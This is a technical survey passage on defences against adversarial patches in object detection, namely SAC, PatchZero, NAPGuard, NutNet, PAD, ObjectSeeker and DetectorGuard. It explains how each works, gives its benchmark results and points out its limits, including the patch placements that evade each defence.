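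For printed patches, SAC uses a segmenter trained on APRICOT photographs in which the patch pixels were marked by hand. The training photographs show 54 patches, and the 138 test photographs show six others. SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). With so few successful attacks, the test is weak evidence of how well SAC works on printed patches in general.

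*Segment and Complete* (SAC) acknowledges that blacking out a patch can destroy useful information if the patch is faint and the object still shows through. It suggests reconstructing the covered area instead, and retraining the detector on images with black blocks so that blacked-out areas disrupt it less. SAC also became less effective when the attacker could change the pixels only slightly. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, patches generated by a diffusion model got past SAC, possibly because SAC had been trained on noise patches.

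### PatchZero and NAPGuard: more textures, more patches

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) resembles SAC in outline. It starts from the observation that patches, however varied, tend to be "highly textured" and look different from natural images. A network examines each pixel, and the defence repaints the suspicious ones with the mean pixel value. Training has two stages and includes attacks on the defence itself. Wu and colleagues point out that it requires images in which every patch pixel is labelled.

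Xu and colleagues claim that PatchZero achieved the best results at the time in image classification, object detection and video classification, with little loss in performance on clean inputs. They also say that it transfers to other patch shapes and attack types. But a patch that looks like a photograph of a dog may lack the unusual texture that the method relies on.

NAPGuard addresses this case by including naturalistic patches in the training data. Wu and colleagues assembled the GAP dataset, which contains 9,266 images, 5,617 of them for training. The images contain 25 different patches from eight published methods, and 15 of the patches are naturalistic. The backgrounds come from the INRIA test set and MS COCO. Wu and colleagues then trained the object detector YOLOv5 to find a single class of object, "patch".

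They assume that the part of a patch that does the damage lies in its high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. In a noise patch this detail stands out, but in a naturalistic patch it resembles the surroundings. During training, they therefore sharpen the whole image, which makes the fine detail of the background more like that of the patch. The detector has to find the patch in both versions, and an additional loss term penalises differences between its internal features for the two:

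L = (1 − α)·L_d + α·L_a + β·L_p

L_d is the ordinary detection loss on the original image, L_a is the same loss on the sharpened image, and L_p is the mean squared difference between the features. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10. The third term discourages the detector from relying on a contrast between patch and background that naturalistic patches may not show.

At inference, NAPGuard also blurs parts of the image before searching it for patches. It chooses these parts by removing fine detail from the image and selecting the areas where the remaining values are more than two standard deviations above the mean. The blurring is meant to suppress natural features and leave the harmful ones visible.

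On the GAP test images, NAPGuard detected patches with an AP of 92.24%, compared with 76.84% for an ordinary YOLOv5 trained on the same data. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training method, which gave 91.89% on its own, while the blurring alone gave 77.19%. The gain was largest, at 61 percentage points, for the patches that the ordinary YOLOv5 detected least well, with an AP of 27.14%.

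SAC and PatchZero scored only 20.31% and 10.70% on the same test images. However, GAP marks patches with boxes, while both methods need pixel-level labels, so Wu and colleagues trained them on their original kinds of data. The comparison therefore tests the training data as much as the designs. It shows how badly a learned defence can do on patches unlike those it was trained on, but not how well SAC would do if trained on naturalistic patches.

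These AP figures measure how well NAPGuard locates patches, not how well an object detector works afterwards. Wu and colleagues leave for future work a larger dataset, other models, tests in real scenes and the use of NAPGuard as a first step in a full defence.

Later results suggest that the background also matters. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on five datasets. Its AP was 99.46% on INRIA, the source of some of its training images, and between 42.92% and 58.15% on the other four. NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch completely, and the paper concludes that it performs poorly on small objects. Since NAPGuard did well against the same attack on INRIA, the drop probably comes more from the new scenes and sizes than from the patches' appearance.

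### NutNet: learning what clean images look like

Adding more patches to the training set can only cover attacks that already exist. NutNet, introduced by Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, instead learns what clean images look like and flags everything else. Like Jedi, it contains an autoencoder, but NutNet's works on the image itself. The autoencoder should reproduce clean image content well and patches badly, so a large difference between input and output (the reconstruction error) suggests a patch.

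Training on clean images alone was not enough, because an autoencoder that only has to reproduce its input can learn to copy anything, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore pasted blocks of random noise, scaled and stretched into different patterns, onto clean images. They trained the network to reproduce the clean images but turn the altered ones into noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They call this destructive training because it deliberately damages the network's ability to reproduce anything unlike a clean image.

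NutNet also cuts each picture into small blocks and processes them separately. A YOLO input of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13. A patch of 52 by 52 pixels covers only 1.6% of the picture, but if it lines up with the grid, it fills 16 blocks. The clean surroundings then don't dilute the autoencoder's error on those blocks.

NutNet combines two masks to cover a patch. The first marks every block whose average reconstruction error exceeds one threshold, and the second marks every pixel whose error exceeds another. NutNet covers only the pixels that both masks mark. The block mask prevents it from covering isolated pixels in clean areas, and the pixel mask lets the cover follow the outline of a tilted or round patch instead of the square grid.

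Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on six object detectors. On average, it raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%. In appearing attacks, where a high AP means the detector detects the attacker's false objects, it lowered AP from 80.1% to 2.0%. The loss on clean images was 0.4%. NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with a million or more in SAC and over 25 million in PatchZero.

NutNet is less attack-specific than SAC or NAPGuard because its training data contains no adversarial patches. But Lin and colleagues based its block size of 13 pixels on a survey of earlier attacks, which found that effective patches were usually at least one thirtieth of the image height. They acknowledge that smaller blocks catch smaller patches but cause more false alarms.

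Random noise may not be a good stand-in for every kind of patch. Lin and colleagues argue that patches always differ from clean images in their meaning, texture or colour. But a 13-by-13 block from a picture of a dog may show only fur, and a dog on a pedestrian's shirt is out of place only when the pedestrian is also visible. If the fur looks real enough, NutNet can detect the patch only by small flaws in texture or colour.

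*NutVLM* (2026) adapts NutNet to vision-language models that answer questions about what a self-driving car's camera sees. In its tests on driving data, the revised version, NutNet++, scored higher than NutNet on all four reported measures, by more than 20 percentage points on two and by 1.0 and 3.5 points on the others.

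## PAD: looking for regions foreign to the picture

PAD (short for "patch-agnostic defense") compares each part of an image with its neighbours, whereas NutNet processes each small block separately. Jing and colleagues designed PAD to work without training, examples of patches or changes to the object detector. It blacks out whatever it identifies as a patch, then passes the image to the detector.

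Jing and colleagues base their argument on how attackers make patches. An attacker optimises a patch separately and then adds it to many different scenes, so the surroundings give no information about its content. They call this semantic independence. The patch also comes from a different source than the rest of the image. It may have come from a different device or gone through a different kind of compression, and they call the resulting difference in image quality spatial heterogeneity. Both properties should hold whatever the patch looks like, whether it is a square of noise or a picture of a dog, and whatever the attacker wants to achieve.

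PAD may therefore work better than Jedi in cluttered scenes. A shelf full of goods has high entropy, so Jedi may flag much of it. But neighbouring parts of the shelf resemble each other, so PAD should not flag it.

Even if every patch has both properties, harmless objects may have them too. A poster on a wall or a photograph printed on a T-shirt has little to do with its surroundings. PAD might black out either one, but this would matter only if the detector needed that part of the picture.

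### Mutual information between neighbouring windows

PAD measures semantic independence with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

A and B are neighbouring windows of the image. H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A|B) is the entropy of A that remains once B is known. Suppose each window contains four grey values in equal numbers, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If each value in B is always paired with the same value in A, B determines A, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If all 16 pairs occur equally often, B gives no information about A, and the mutual information is 0.

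PAD slides a window over the image and computes its mutual information with the windows above, below, to the left and to the right. The average becomes the window's value in a heat map, in which high values are supposed to mark likely patches:

heat = (1/n) · Σ I(Wᵢ; W)

W is the current window and the Wᵢ are its n neighbours, where n is four except at the edges of the image.

As printed, this formula contradicts the argument for it. A patch independent of its surroundings should share little information with them, but the formula gives the most heat to windows that share the most. The later steps keep the hottest parts of the map, and no printed equation reverses the scale. Jing and colleagues explain in their supplement that complex backgrounds score low on semantic independence because adjacent regions are related, so they evidently intended heat to fall as mutual information rises. The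 printed formula may leave out a step.

Reversing the scale would create another problem. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either window, so a window of clear sky with an entropy of 0 bits shares no information with any other window. On a reversed scale, it would look as foreign as possible. Large patches are also difficult, because a window in the middle of one has only other parts of the patch as neighbours.

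Later papers disagree about whether mutual information (MI) is high or low over a patch. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that it drops sharply there, but acknowledges that it is also low in flat regions without a patch. Yet the printed heat map of the paper's defence, APEX, also rises with MI. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports "abnormally high MI values" over patches, although its plots cover only one image.

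A small calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how random noise can produce a high value. It uses two neighbouring windows of 8 by 8 pixels, each with 64 different grey values in random order, and pairs the pixels at matching positions. In so small a sample, each grey value in one window predicts a single grey value in the other, so the formula gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the highest possible result. Two windows of clear sky give 0 bits. Larger windows reduce the error, but even PatchBlock's 50-by-50 windows have only 2,500 pixels for 65,536 possible pairs of grey values.

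If PAD works exactly as printed, this part may therefore respond to noisy texture, much as Jedi does, rather than to meaning. The heat maps in the supplement are some evidence against this, because complex backgrounds that are hot on an entropy map are cooler on PAD's. The test results are valid for whichever version Jing and colleagues ran, but good results alone don't show that semantic independence is the reason for them.

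### Traces of earlier compression

PAD's second heat map uses an idea from research on detecting forged photographs. JPEG compression turns each small block of an image into a set of coefficients, which describe its coarse and fine patterns. It then divides each coefficient F by a step size Q and rounds the result:

F_q = round(F / Q)

A larger step size saves more space but loses more detail. The step size also leaves a trace in the coefficients. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4, and decompression turns this into 40. Compressing the image again with the same step size changes nothing, since 40 is already a multiple of 10. But a step size of 6 turns 40 into 6.7, which rounds to 7, and decompression gives 42.

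Suppose that an attacker saves a patch with a step size of 10 and pastes it into a photograph saved with a step size of 6. If PAD recompresses the whole image with a step size of 6, the photograph stays almost the same while the patch changes. PAD measures the change at each pixel:

D(x, y, Q_r) = (1/c) · Σ [f(x, y, i) − f_r(x, y, i)]²

Here f and f_r are the pixel's values before and after recompression, i runs over the c colour channels, and Q_r is the quality setting, which determines the step sizes. PAD then smooths the map to reduce the influence of local differences in texture.

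A step size of 10 would reverse the result, because the photograph would change and the patch would not. PAD uses different quality settings, but Jing and colleagues do not explain how it selects or combines the resulting maps. The choice matters because a patch can be the hottest region at one setting and the coolest at another.

### From two heat maps to a black mask

PAD rescales each of its two heat maps to run from 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weights. Because it rescales the maps separately for each image, the hottest point in each map gets 255 even if the image has no patch.

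Jing and colleagues then set a separate cut-off for each image, because heat depends strongly on the scene. The cut-off is the 80th percentile of the pixels' heat values (p = 0.8). For n pixels sorted from lowest to highest heat, this is the value at position (n − 1) · p, counting from zero. If the position falls between two pixels, PAD interpolates. It sets everything below the cut-off to zero.

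The cut-off adapts to each image, but p is fixed, so about 20% of the pixels pass whether or not the image contains a patch, unless many pixels have exactly the same heat. The threshold therefore does not test for the presence of a patch. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, about 34,600 of the 173,056 pixels pass. A patch of 52 by 52 pixels has 2,704, so even if the whole patch passes, it makes up only 8% of the pixels that remain. The other 92% are ordinary parts of the picture.

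The next step removes most of the ordinary pixels. PAD uses erosion, which shrinks each hot area from its edges inwards, and dilation, which expands it again. Erosion followed by dilation deletes small spots and thin connections, while larger areas return to roughly their original size. The reverse order fills small holes. PAD removes spots, fills holes, then removes spots again. According to the supplement, the tool sizes for these three operations are 2/80, 1/80 and 3/80 of the image's shorter side, or about 10, 5 and 16 pixels for an image of 416 by 416 pixels.

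The remaining hot areas rarely match a patch's outline, so PAD also uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that divides a picture into regions. PAD covers every region in which more than 50% of the pixels are hot. If 1,900 of a patch's 2,704 pixels are hot, or 70%, PAD covers the whole patch. The same number of hot pixels on a wall that SAM outlines as one region of 12,000 pixels is only 16% of the region, so PAD leaves the wall visible.

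SAM does not need to recognise patches, and Jing and colleagues say that any similar pre-trained network could replace it. But the result depends on how the network divides the picture. If a patch shows a dog's head and the network separates the head from its background, each part has to pass the test on its own. If the network merges a patch with a pedestrian's shirt, PAD covers both or neither.

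Finally, PAD fills the selected regions with black. Jing and colleagues compared this with Jedi's more elaborate filling method, using nine patches and five detectors. Black gave a higher mAP in 38 of the 45 combinations. They conclude that the filling method matters little once a defence has located the patch accurately.

### What "no prior knowledge" leaves in place

PAD uses no patches for training, and Jing and colleagues kept its settings the same for every type of patch. But these settings imply limits on a patch's size.

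The last round of erosion removes hot areas narrower than about 3.75% of the image's shorter side. When Lin and colleagues designed NutNet, they took a similar figure, one thirtieth of the image height (about 3.3%), as the size of the smallest effective patch. The match may be a coincidence, and the hot area may be somewhat larger than the patch itself, but the designers of both defences had to decide how small a spot they could safely ignore.

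PAD also has an upper limit on patch size, because only the hottest 20% of pixels pass its threshold. If a patch covers 30% of the image, at most two thirds of it can pass, which is still enough for the SAM test. If it covers more than 40%, less than half of it can pass, and PAD will normally leave it visible if SAM outlines it as a single region. Jing and colleagues' claim that PAD imposes no limit on the share of the image that patches cover is therefore not strictly true. In practice, the lower limit probably matters more, since attackers can seldom cover 40% of the picture.

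APEX reduces the problem of small patches by searching only parts of the image. Wang and colleagues run an object detector with a very low confidence threshold to find areas that might contain a person. They then crop these areas and compute a separate heat map for each, so the patch fills a larger share of the crop. This relies on the patch being on or near an object that the detector still weakly recognises.

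Jing and colleagues report that PAD changes mAP on clean images by less than half a percentage point for every detector. They attribute this to erosion, which removes scattered hot spots. A large hot area would survive erosion, however, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes PAD mistaking buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

### Comparison with four other defences

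Jing and colleagues compared PAD with LGS, SAC, Jedi and ObjectSeeker on the INRIA Person test images. They used five detectors, all trained on MS COCO: Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO. The 11 patches came from all three families:

- two DPatch squares of localized noise, 75 and 100 pixels wide
- three printable patches by Thys and colleagues
- six naturalistic patches by Hu and colleagues.

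The printable and naturalistic patches appeared on almost every visible pedestrian, including small, distant ones, so many images contained several patches. All of these patches were digital. The table below gives the mean mAP for each family with Faster R-CNN, which scored 96.1% on clean images without a defence.

| Defence | Localized noise | Printable | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 55.9% | 65.2% |
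| LGS | 96.0% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 28.3% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| PAD | 96.3% | 87.1% | 83.5% |

Four of the five defences almost completely undo the damage from localized noise, so their results on DPatch hardly differ. The differences are much larger for naturalistic patches, where SAC improves mAP by only about one percentage point and PAD by 18.

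PAD also had the highest mAP for every patch on the other detectors. With YOLOv5s, its mean mAP on the six naturalistic patches was 62.9%, compared with 34.8% without a defence and 95.7% on clean images. The naturalistic patch P1 was the hardest for PAD on all five detectors. With YOLOv2, PAD raised the mAP under this patch only from 12.1% to 35.8%.

Jing and colleagues measured localisation recall to see whether the defences found the patches. A patch counts as found if the defence covers at least half of its area. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, with the range across the patches in each family.

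| Defence | Localized noise | Printable | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 34–38% | 0–30% |
| Jedi | 9–41% | 29–35% | 27–36% |
| PAD | 100% | 65–86% | 31–81% |

SAC found between 0% and 1.3% of the patches for five of the six naturalistic designs, and 29.7% for the sixth. This supports the view that its segmenter learned to recognise noise rather than patches in general. PAD's lowest result, 31.2%, was for P1, which also explains the small improvement in mAP.

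This measure does not penalise a defence for covering too much, so a very large mask would score well, as Jing and colleagues point out. They reply that such a mask would lower the mAP, and that PAD has the best results on both measures. A defence does not always need to find the patch. Jedi located only 9.4% of the smaller DPatch squares, yet the mAP rose from 52.5% to 94.2%. Either covering less than half of a patch was enough, or another part of Jedi's processing disrupted the attack.

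With Faster R-CNN, ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence on 10 of the 11 patches and only slightly better on the other. Jing and colleagues explain that ObjectSeeker defends only against hiding attacks and that its assumption fails when there are several patches. The experiment therefore tests ObjectSeeker outside its threat model and gives little information about how well it works within it.

The other comparisons also depend on the set-up. Jing and colleagues used larger blocks for LGS than Naseer and colleagues had, and they adjusted Jedi's settings for some patches because the defaults worked less well. They kept SAC's training on noise. In the later benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet and PAD had the two highest mean APs, at 76.53% and 76.12%.

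The supplement adds attacks and data sets to the main comparison. Against T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, PAD raised the mAP on INRIA from 17.1% to 74.9%, while Jedi, the next best defence, reached 40.2%. On pictures of people from COCO, PAD was again the best but raised the mAP only from 10.6% to 30.9%. Its advantage was much smaller against noise attacks. Against DPatch on COCO, the mAP was 45.1% with PAD and 44.1% with SAC, and in a test on Pascal VOC, it was 67.1% with PAD and 66.1% with PatchZero. PAD therefore seems to benefit most from needing no patch data when the trained defence it is compared with has learned from a different kind of patch than the one used in the attack.

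### Printed patches and the quality difference

In the digital tests, most of PAD's success came from the recompression heat map, which picks out differences in image quality. Jing and colleagues tested PAD on five patches with YOLOv8n, using each heat map alone and both together. The average mAP was 78.6% with mutual information alone, 84.0% with recompression alone and 84.4% with both. Adding mutual information to recompression improved the results for two patches, left one unchanged and slightly worsened the other two.

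This setting favours recompression because a patch pasted into an image file usually has a different compression history from the image, though the difference partly depends on how the experimenter saved them. When a printed patch is photographed in a real scene, the same lens and sensor record the patch and its surroundings, and the camera compresses them together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality may then be smaller, and they expect semantic independence to matter more.

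They tested this on the development set of APRICOT. A lower attack success rate is better here.

| Heat map used | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv8n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information alone | 3.03% | 0.62% | 0% | 0% | 0.27% |
| Recompression alone | 4.54% | 1.52% | 0.64% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Both | 2.27% | 0.43% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.42% |

Mutual information did better than recompression on four detectors and equally well on the fifth, as Jing and colleagues had predicted. But attacks on APRICOT seldom succeed even without a defence, as in SAC's test. In a set the size of SAC's, one photograph accounts for about 0.7 percentage points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to show much.

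PAD's attack success rate of 2.27% is practically equal to SAC's 2.17%. This is a good result for PAD, because SAC had trained on other APRICOT photographs and PAD had not, but here too the small number of successful attacks leaves the ranking uncertain. Jedi also reduced the success rate, although it did not find the patches in the example that Jing and colleagues show. They attribute the reduction to the resizing that Jedi's autoencoder requires.

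The PAD paper also reports a larger test, in which people were filmed holding printed copies of the three printable and six naturalistic patches in five indoor and outdoor scenes. The test used 1,100 images from these videos, selected because the attacks in them were relatively successful. With YOLOv8n, PAD had a better precision–recall curve than Jedi and SAC, and SAC's curve was the same as with no defence. This is stronger evidence than APRICOT that PAD can work on printed patches, because the attacks succeeded more often. However, the test used the same nine patch designs as the digital experiments, so it doesn't show that PAD can handle new ones.

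Jing and colleagues kept the equal weights for all of these tests. They expect separate weights for digital and printed attacks to work better, but a defender would need to know the kind of attack in advance to choose them.

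## ObjectSeeker: covering part of the picture without looking for the patch

PAD and the other defences described so far search an image for some sign of a patch, so an attacker can try to make a patch without that sign. ObjectSeeker (also written Object Seeker or Obj. Seeker) instead covers part of the image without searching for the patch, runs an ordinary object detector on the rest, and repeats this with many different parts covered. When the cover hides the whole patch, the patch's pixels cannot affect the detector, whatever they look like.

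Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) designed *ObjectSeeker* to defend against hiding attacks and published it at a security conference in 2023. They could make it a certified defence because their argument for its robustness does not depend on the patch's content.

### Cutting the image in two

ObjectSeeker draws k vertical and k horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts. Xiang and colleagues call these halves, although most are unequal. ObjectSeeker blacks out one part and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. It runs the detector twice for each of the 2k lines and once on the uncovered image, which makes 4k + 1 runs, or 121 with the default of k = 30.

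For example, suppose an image is 1,240 pixels wide and 930 pixels high. With k = 30, there is a vertical line every 40 pixels and a horizontal line every 30. A pedestrian occupies a box from 560 to 760 pixels across and 200 to 800 down. A patch from 500 to 620 pixels across and 440 to 560 down covers part of the pedestrian's left side. The table shows, for each direction, the best cut that hides the whole patch.

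| Part left visible | Share of the pedestrian's box still visible |
|---|---|
| Right of the line at 640 | 60% |
| Left of the line at 480 | 0% |
| Above the line at 420 | 37% |
| Below the line at 570 | 38% |

The detector has three chances to find the pedestrian with the patch hidden, and one detection is enough. If the attacker moves the patch to the middle of the body, the best vertical cut leaves only 20% of the box visible, so the horizontal cuts work better. Any cut that hides the centre of an object leaves at most half of the object visible, however small the patch is.

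More lines allow cuts closer to the edge of the patch. But in tests by Xiang and colleagues, the share of objects with a guarantee hardly increased beyond k = 30.

### Removing repeated boxes

The detector may find the same object in dozens of the covered images, often with a box around only part of it. ObjectSeeker compares each of these boxes with the boxes of the same class from the full image. It uses intersection over area (IoA), the share of box A that lies inside box B:

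IoA(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

ObjectSeeker discards a box from a covered image as a repeat if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box from the full image. This fraction, called IoA, works better here than the usual measure, IoU. For example, a box around the front half of a motorbike has an IoU of only 0.5 with the box around the whole motorbike, but its IoA is 1.

In a successful hiding attack, the detector produces no box for the object in the full image. ObjectSeeker therefore keeps the boxes from the covered images and merges those that largely contain one another. It outputs the merged boxes along with every box from the full image.

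### What a certificate proves

A certificate applies to one labelled object in one image and to a stated set of possible patches, such as all squares covering 1% of the image at any distance from the object. It guarantees that ObjectSeeker will output a box of the correct class that overlaps the object, whatever pixels the attacker puts in the patch.

The proof relies on a simple fact. Once a cover hides the whole patch, the attacked image and the clean image look exactly the same. Xiang and colleagues can therefore run the detector on covered versions of the clean image and know what it will find under any attack. For each object, the certification procedure works as follows:

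1. Choose one of the possible patch positions.
2. Find every cover that would hide the entire patch there.
3. Run the detector on the clean image with each of these covers.
4. Check whether at least one of the resulting boxes is good enough to survive the pruning of repeats.
5. Repeat this for all other patch positions. If any position fails, the object gets no certificate.

The fourth step is necessary because the attacker can still interfere with the pruning. The patch remains visible in the full image, where it might make the detector report a false box. If that box overlaps a good box from a covered image, ObjectSeeker may discard the good one.

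But to cause this, the false box must contain more than 60% of the good box, so it will usually cover part of the object too. Let G be the true box around the object, M the good box from a covered image, and τ the pruning threshold of 0.6. Any full-image box that displaces M covers more than the following share of the object:

(τ · |M| − |M \ G|) / |G|

|M \ G| is the area of M that lies outside the object. Suppose the object's box has an area of 10,000 pixels and M has 5,000, of which 500 lie outside the object. The result is (3,000 − 500) / 10,000, or 25%, so an attacker who removes M must leave another box of the same class that covers over a quarter of the object. If 3,000 or more of M's pixels were outside the object, the result would be zero or less, and M could not support a certificate. Merging boxes is not a problem, because it can only increase the area they cover.

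In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues set the required coverage, T, to zero, partly to compare ObjectSeeker fairly with DetectorGuard. Any overlap with the object is then enough to meet the requirement. The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the box can be. A box around the entire image has an IoA of 1 with every object, although it gives no information about where the object is.

This makes the guarantee weaker than the word "recovery" suggests. Xiang and colleagues show that any certified alarm-based defence could have the same guarantee if it returned an image-sized box for each class instead of raising an alarm. They argue that ObjectSeeker is still more useful in practice, because it can return reasonable boxes where an alarm-based defence would raise a false alarm.

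A guarantee based on IoU would require a reasonably tight box, but it is much harder to prove when the patch is on or near the object. Xiang and colleagues developed a second version of ObjectSeeker that gives this guarantee only for patches far from the object. With the detector YOLOR, it certified an IoU above 0.5 for 48.3% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 37.8% of those in MS COCO.

### DetectorGuard: comparing two opinions

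*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that is less accurate but harder to attack. The second network estimates whether an object is present in each part of the image, and DetectorGuard compares this map with the ordinary detector's boxes.

The second network is hard to attack because each of its local features depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels. A small patch can therefore corrupt only a limited number of them. If a patch is p pixels wide, each feature depends on a region r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, the number of corrupted features along each axis is at most

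⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 8 pixels, this is 64/8 = 8. On a map of 48 by 48 features, the patch can corrupt at most 64 of 2,304, or about 3%. Xiang and Mittal also set all negative evidence for an object to zero before they add up the features. An attacker can therefore remove the evidence from the corrupted features but cannot make them count against the object.

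DetectorGuard then handles three cases:

- If a box and the map both indicate an object, it accepts the box.
- If there is a box but the map shows nothing, it also accepts the box, because the second network often misses real objects.
- If the map shows a large cluster of evidence with no box to account for it, DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal consider every patch position in turn, remove all the evidence that a patch there could corrupt, and check whether a large enough cluster remains. If the check succeeds for every position, a hiding attack will either fail to completely hide the object or cause an alarm.

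This design hardly affects performance on clean images, but the second network's weakness limits how many objects the design can certify. It also gives no guarantee about an object's class, and it returns no detections once it raises an alarm.

### Certified recall by patch location

Certified recall is the share of labelled objects that receive a certificate. Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on Pascal VOC, MS COCO and KITTI, a driving dataset with cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image and sorted its possible locations into three groups. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height or width away from the object, an "over" patch covers at least part of the object's box, and a "close" patch is anywhere else.

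The table shows the results with YOLOR. The ObjectSeeker figures are for a version that does not certify classes, because DetectorGuard does not certify them.

| Data set | Patch location | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Far | 61.9% | 32.7% |
| VOC | Close | 49.8% | 25.1% |
| VOC | Over | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| COCO | Far | 44.6% | 13.7% |
| COCO | Close | 31.8% | 8.0% |
| COCO | Over | 18.1% | 3.0% |
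| KITTI | Far | 82.6% | 24.2% |
| KITTI | Close | 49.0% | 8.3% |
| KITTI | Over | 10.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every row. Certifying the class as well lowers its figures by at most 3.5 percentage points. With a different detector based on the Swin Transformer network, ObjectSeeker certified 70.8% of VOC objects against far patches, while DetectorGuard certified 31.2%.

On clean images, ObjectSeeker's AP with YOLOR was 93.2% on VOC, 69.8% on COCO and 93.0% on KITTI, compared with 94.3%, 70.3% and 93.2% without a defence. DetectorGuard's AP was almost the same as ObjectSeeker's. ObjectSeeker has no alarm, but DetectorGuard does, and it raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean images in VOC, 2.4% in COCO and 0.2% in KITTI.

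For these figures, Xiang and colleagues adjusted the confidence threshold so that the defended detector found 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% of those in COCO. On KITTI, certified recall against far patches is therefore higher than ordinary recall on clean images. This is possible because an ordinary detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5, while a certificate requires only that the box touch the object.

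Certified recall falls when the guarantee has to cover more of the object. Xiang and colleagues averaged the VOC results over different values of T, using the version that also certifies classes. The average was 34.5% for far patches, compared with 58.9% when T is zero. It was 25.7% for close patches, compared with 46.7%, and 4.35% for patches over the object, compared with 18.0%.

The figures for patches over the object are the lowest, and they matter most for printable patches, which people wear or hold. The low figures are partly unavoidable, since 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch, which may cover them completely. An object without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because it goes uncertified if the guarantee fails at even one patch position, whether or not a real attack would succeed there.

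### What ObjectSeeker assumes

ObjectSeeker assumes the attacker wants to hide an object. It never removes a box the detector reported for the full image, so if a patch makes the detector report a false object, that object stays in the output. For the same reason, an attacker may be able to add a box with the wrong class even when ObjectSeeker guarantees one with the right class.

The object must also remain partly visible. Xiang and colleagues consider this condition reasonable because neither a human nor a machine can detect an object that is completely covered. In practice, the visible part must also be large and distinctive enough for an ordinary detector to recognise, and it must be possible to draw a line between it and the patch.

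ObjectSeeker also accepts a box from a covered image only if the detector is especially confident about it (at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC). A lower threshold would allow more certificates but also more incorrect boxes. The high threshold probably helps explain why ObjectSeeker cannot certify some objects even against distant patches, which a cut can hide while leaving the whole object visible.

The third condition is that there is only one patch. The defender does not need to know its shape, size or location, which is what Xiang and colleagues mean by "patch-agnostic". They apply the term only to inference, the procedure that runs on new images. The lines and thresholds stay the same whatever patch the defender expects.

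Certification, by contrast, requires a stated patch size, because nobody can prove a guarantee against an attacker with unlimited power. It also requires the true box around each object, so researchers can only do it on labelled test images. A certified recall of 61.9% on VOC measures the defence's performance on that test set, but a self-driving car cannot use it to determine whether the pedestrian in front of it is one of the certified objects.

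Fixed settings work against single patches of various shapes and sizes. On VOC, Xiang and colleagues tried rectangular patches that covered 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 1:16 to 16:1. Certified recall hardly changed for far and close patches, and stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches over the object. When they increased the patch's area from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall fell noticeably only for patches over the object. Enlarging a distant patch makes little difference because a line can still pass between it and the object.

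### When one cut cannot hide every patch

ObjectSeeker can sometimes withstand more than one patch. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the attacker places one patch just to the left of the pedestrian and another just to the right, both between 440 and 560 pixels down. A vertical cut can hide only one of them without hiding the pedestrian. But a horizontal cut at 570 hides everything above it, including both patches, and leaves the pedestrian's legs visible. If the detector recognises a person from the legs, the defence works.

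If an object has patches on all four sides, no single cut can show part of the object while hiding all four patches, however many lines ObjectSeeker uses. If the visible part of the image lies to the left of a vertical line and includes any of the object, it also includes everything further left, including the patch on that side. The same is true of the other three directions.

Two patches are enough if the attacker places them diagonally, one entirely above and to the left of the object and the other entirely below and to the right. Any visible part that includes some of the object also includes the first patch if it extends to the left or top edge of the image, and the second if it extends to the right or bottom edge. The attack may still fail, because whichever patch remains visible has to hide the object on its own from outside the object's box, as Lee and Kolter's patch can.

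ObjectSeeker therefore needs a different set of covers for several patches, and Xiang and colleagues tested one for two patches. They combined every cover in the original set with every other, so two cuts could hide different parts of the image at once. This solves the diagonal case, because one cut can remove everything to the left of the object and the other everything to the right, but patches on all four sides would require four cuts.

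The amount of computation rises quickly. Xiang and colleagues used 40 covers instead of the usual 120, which gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations. Removing duplicates and combinations that hide the entire image leaves 530. The usual 120 covers would leave 4,590.

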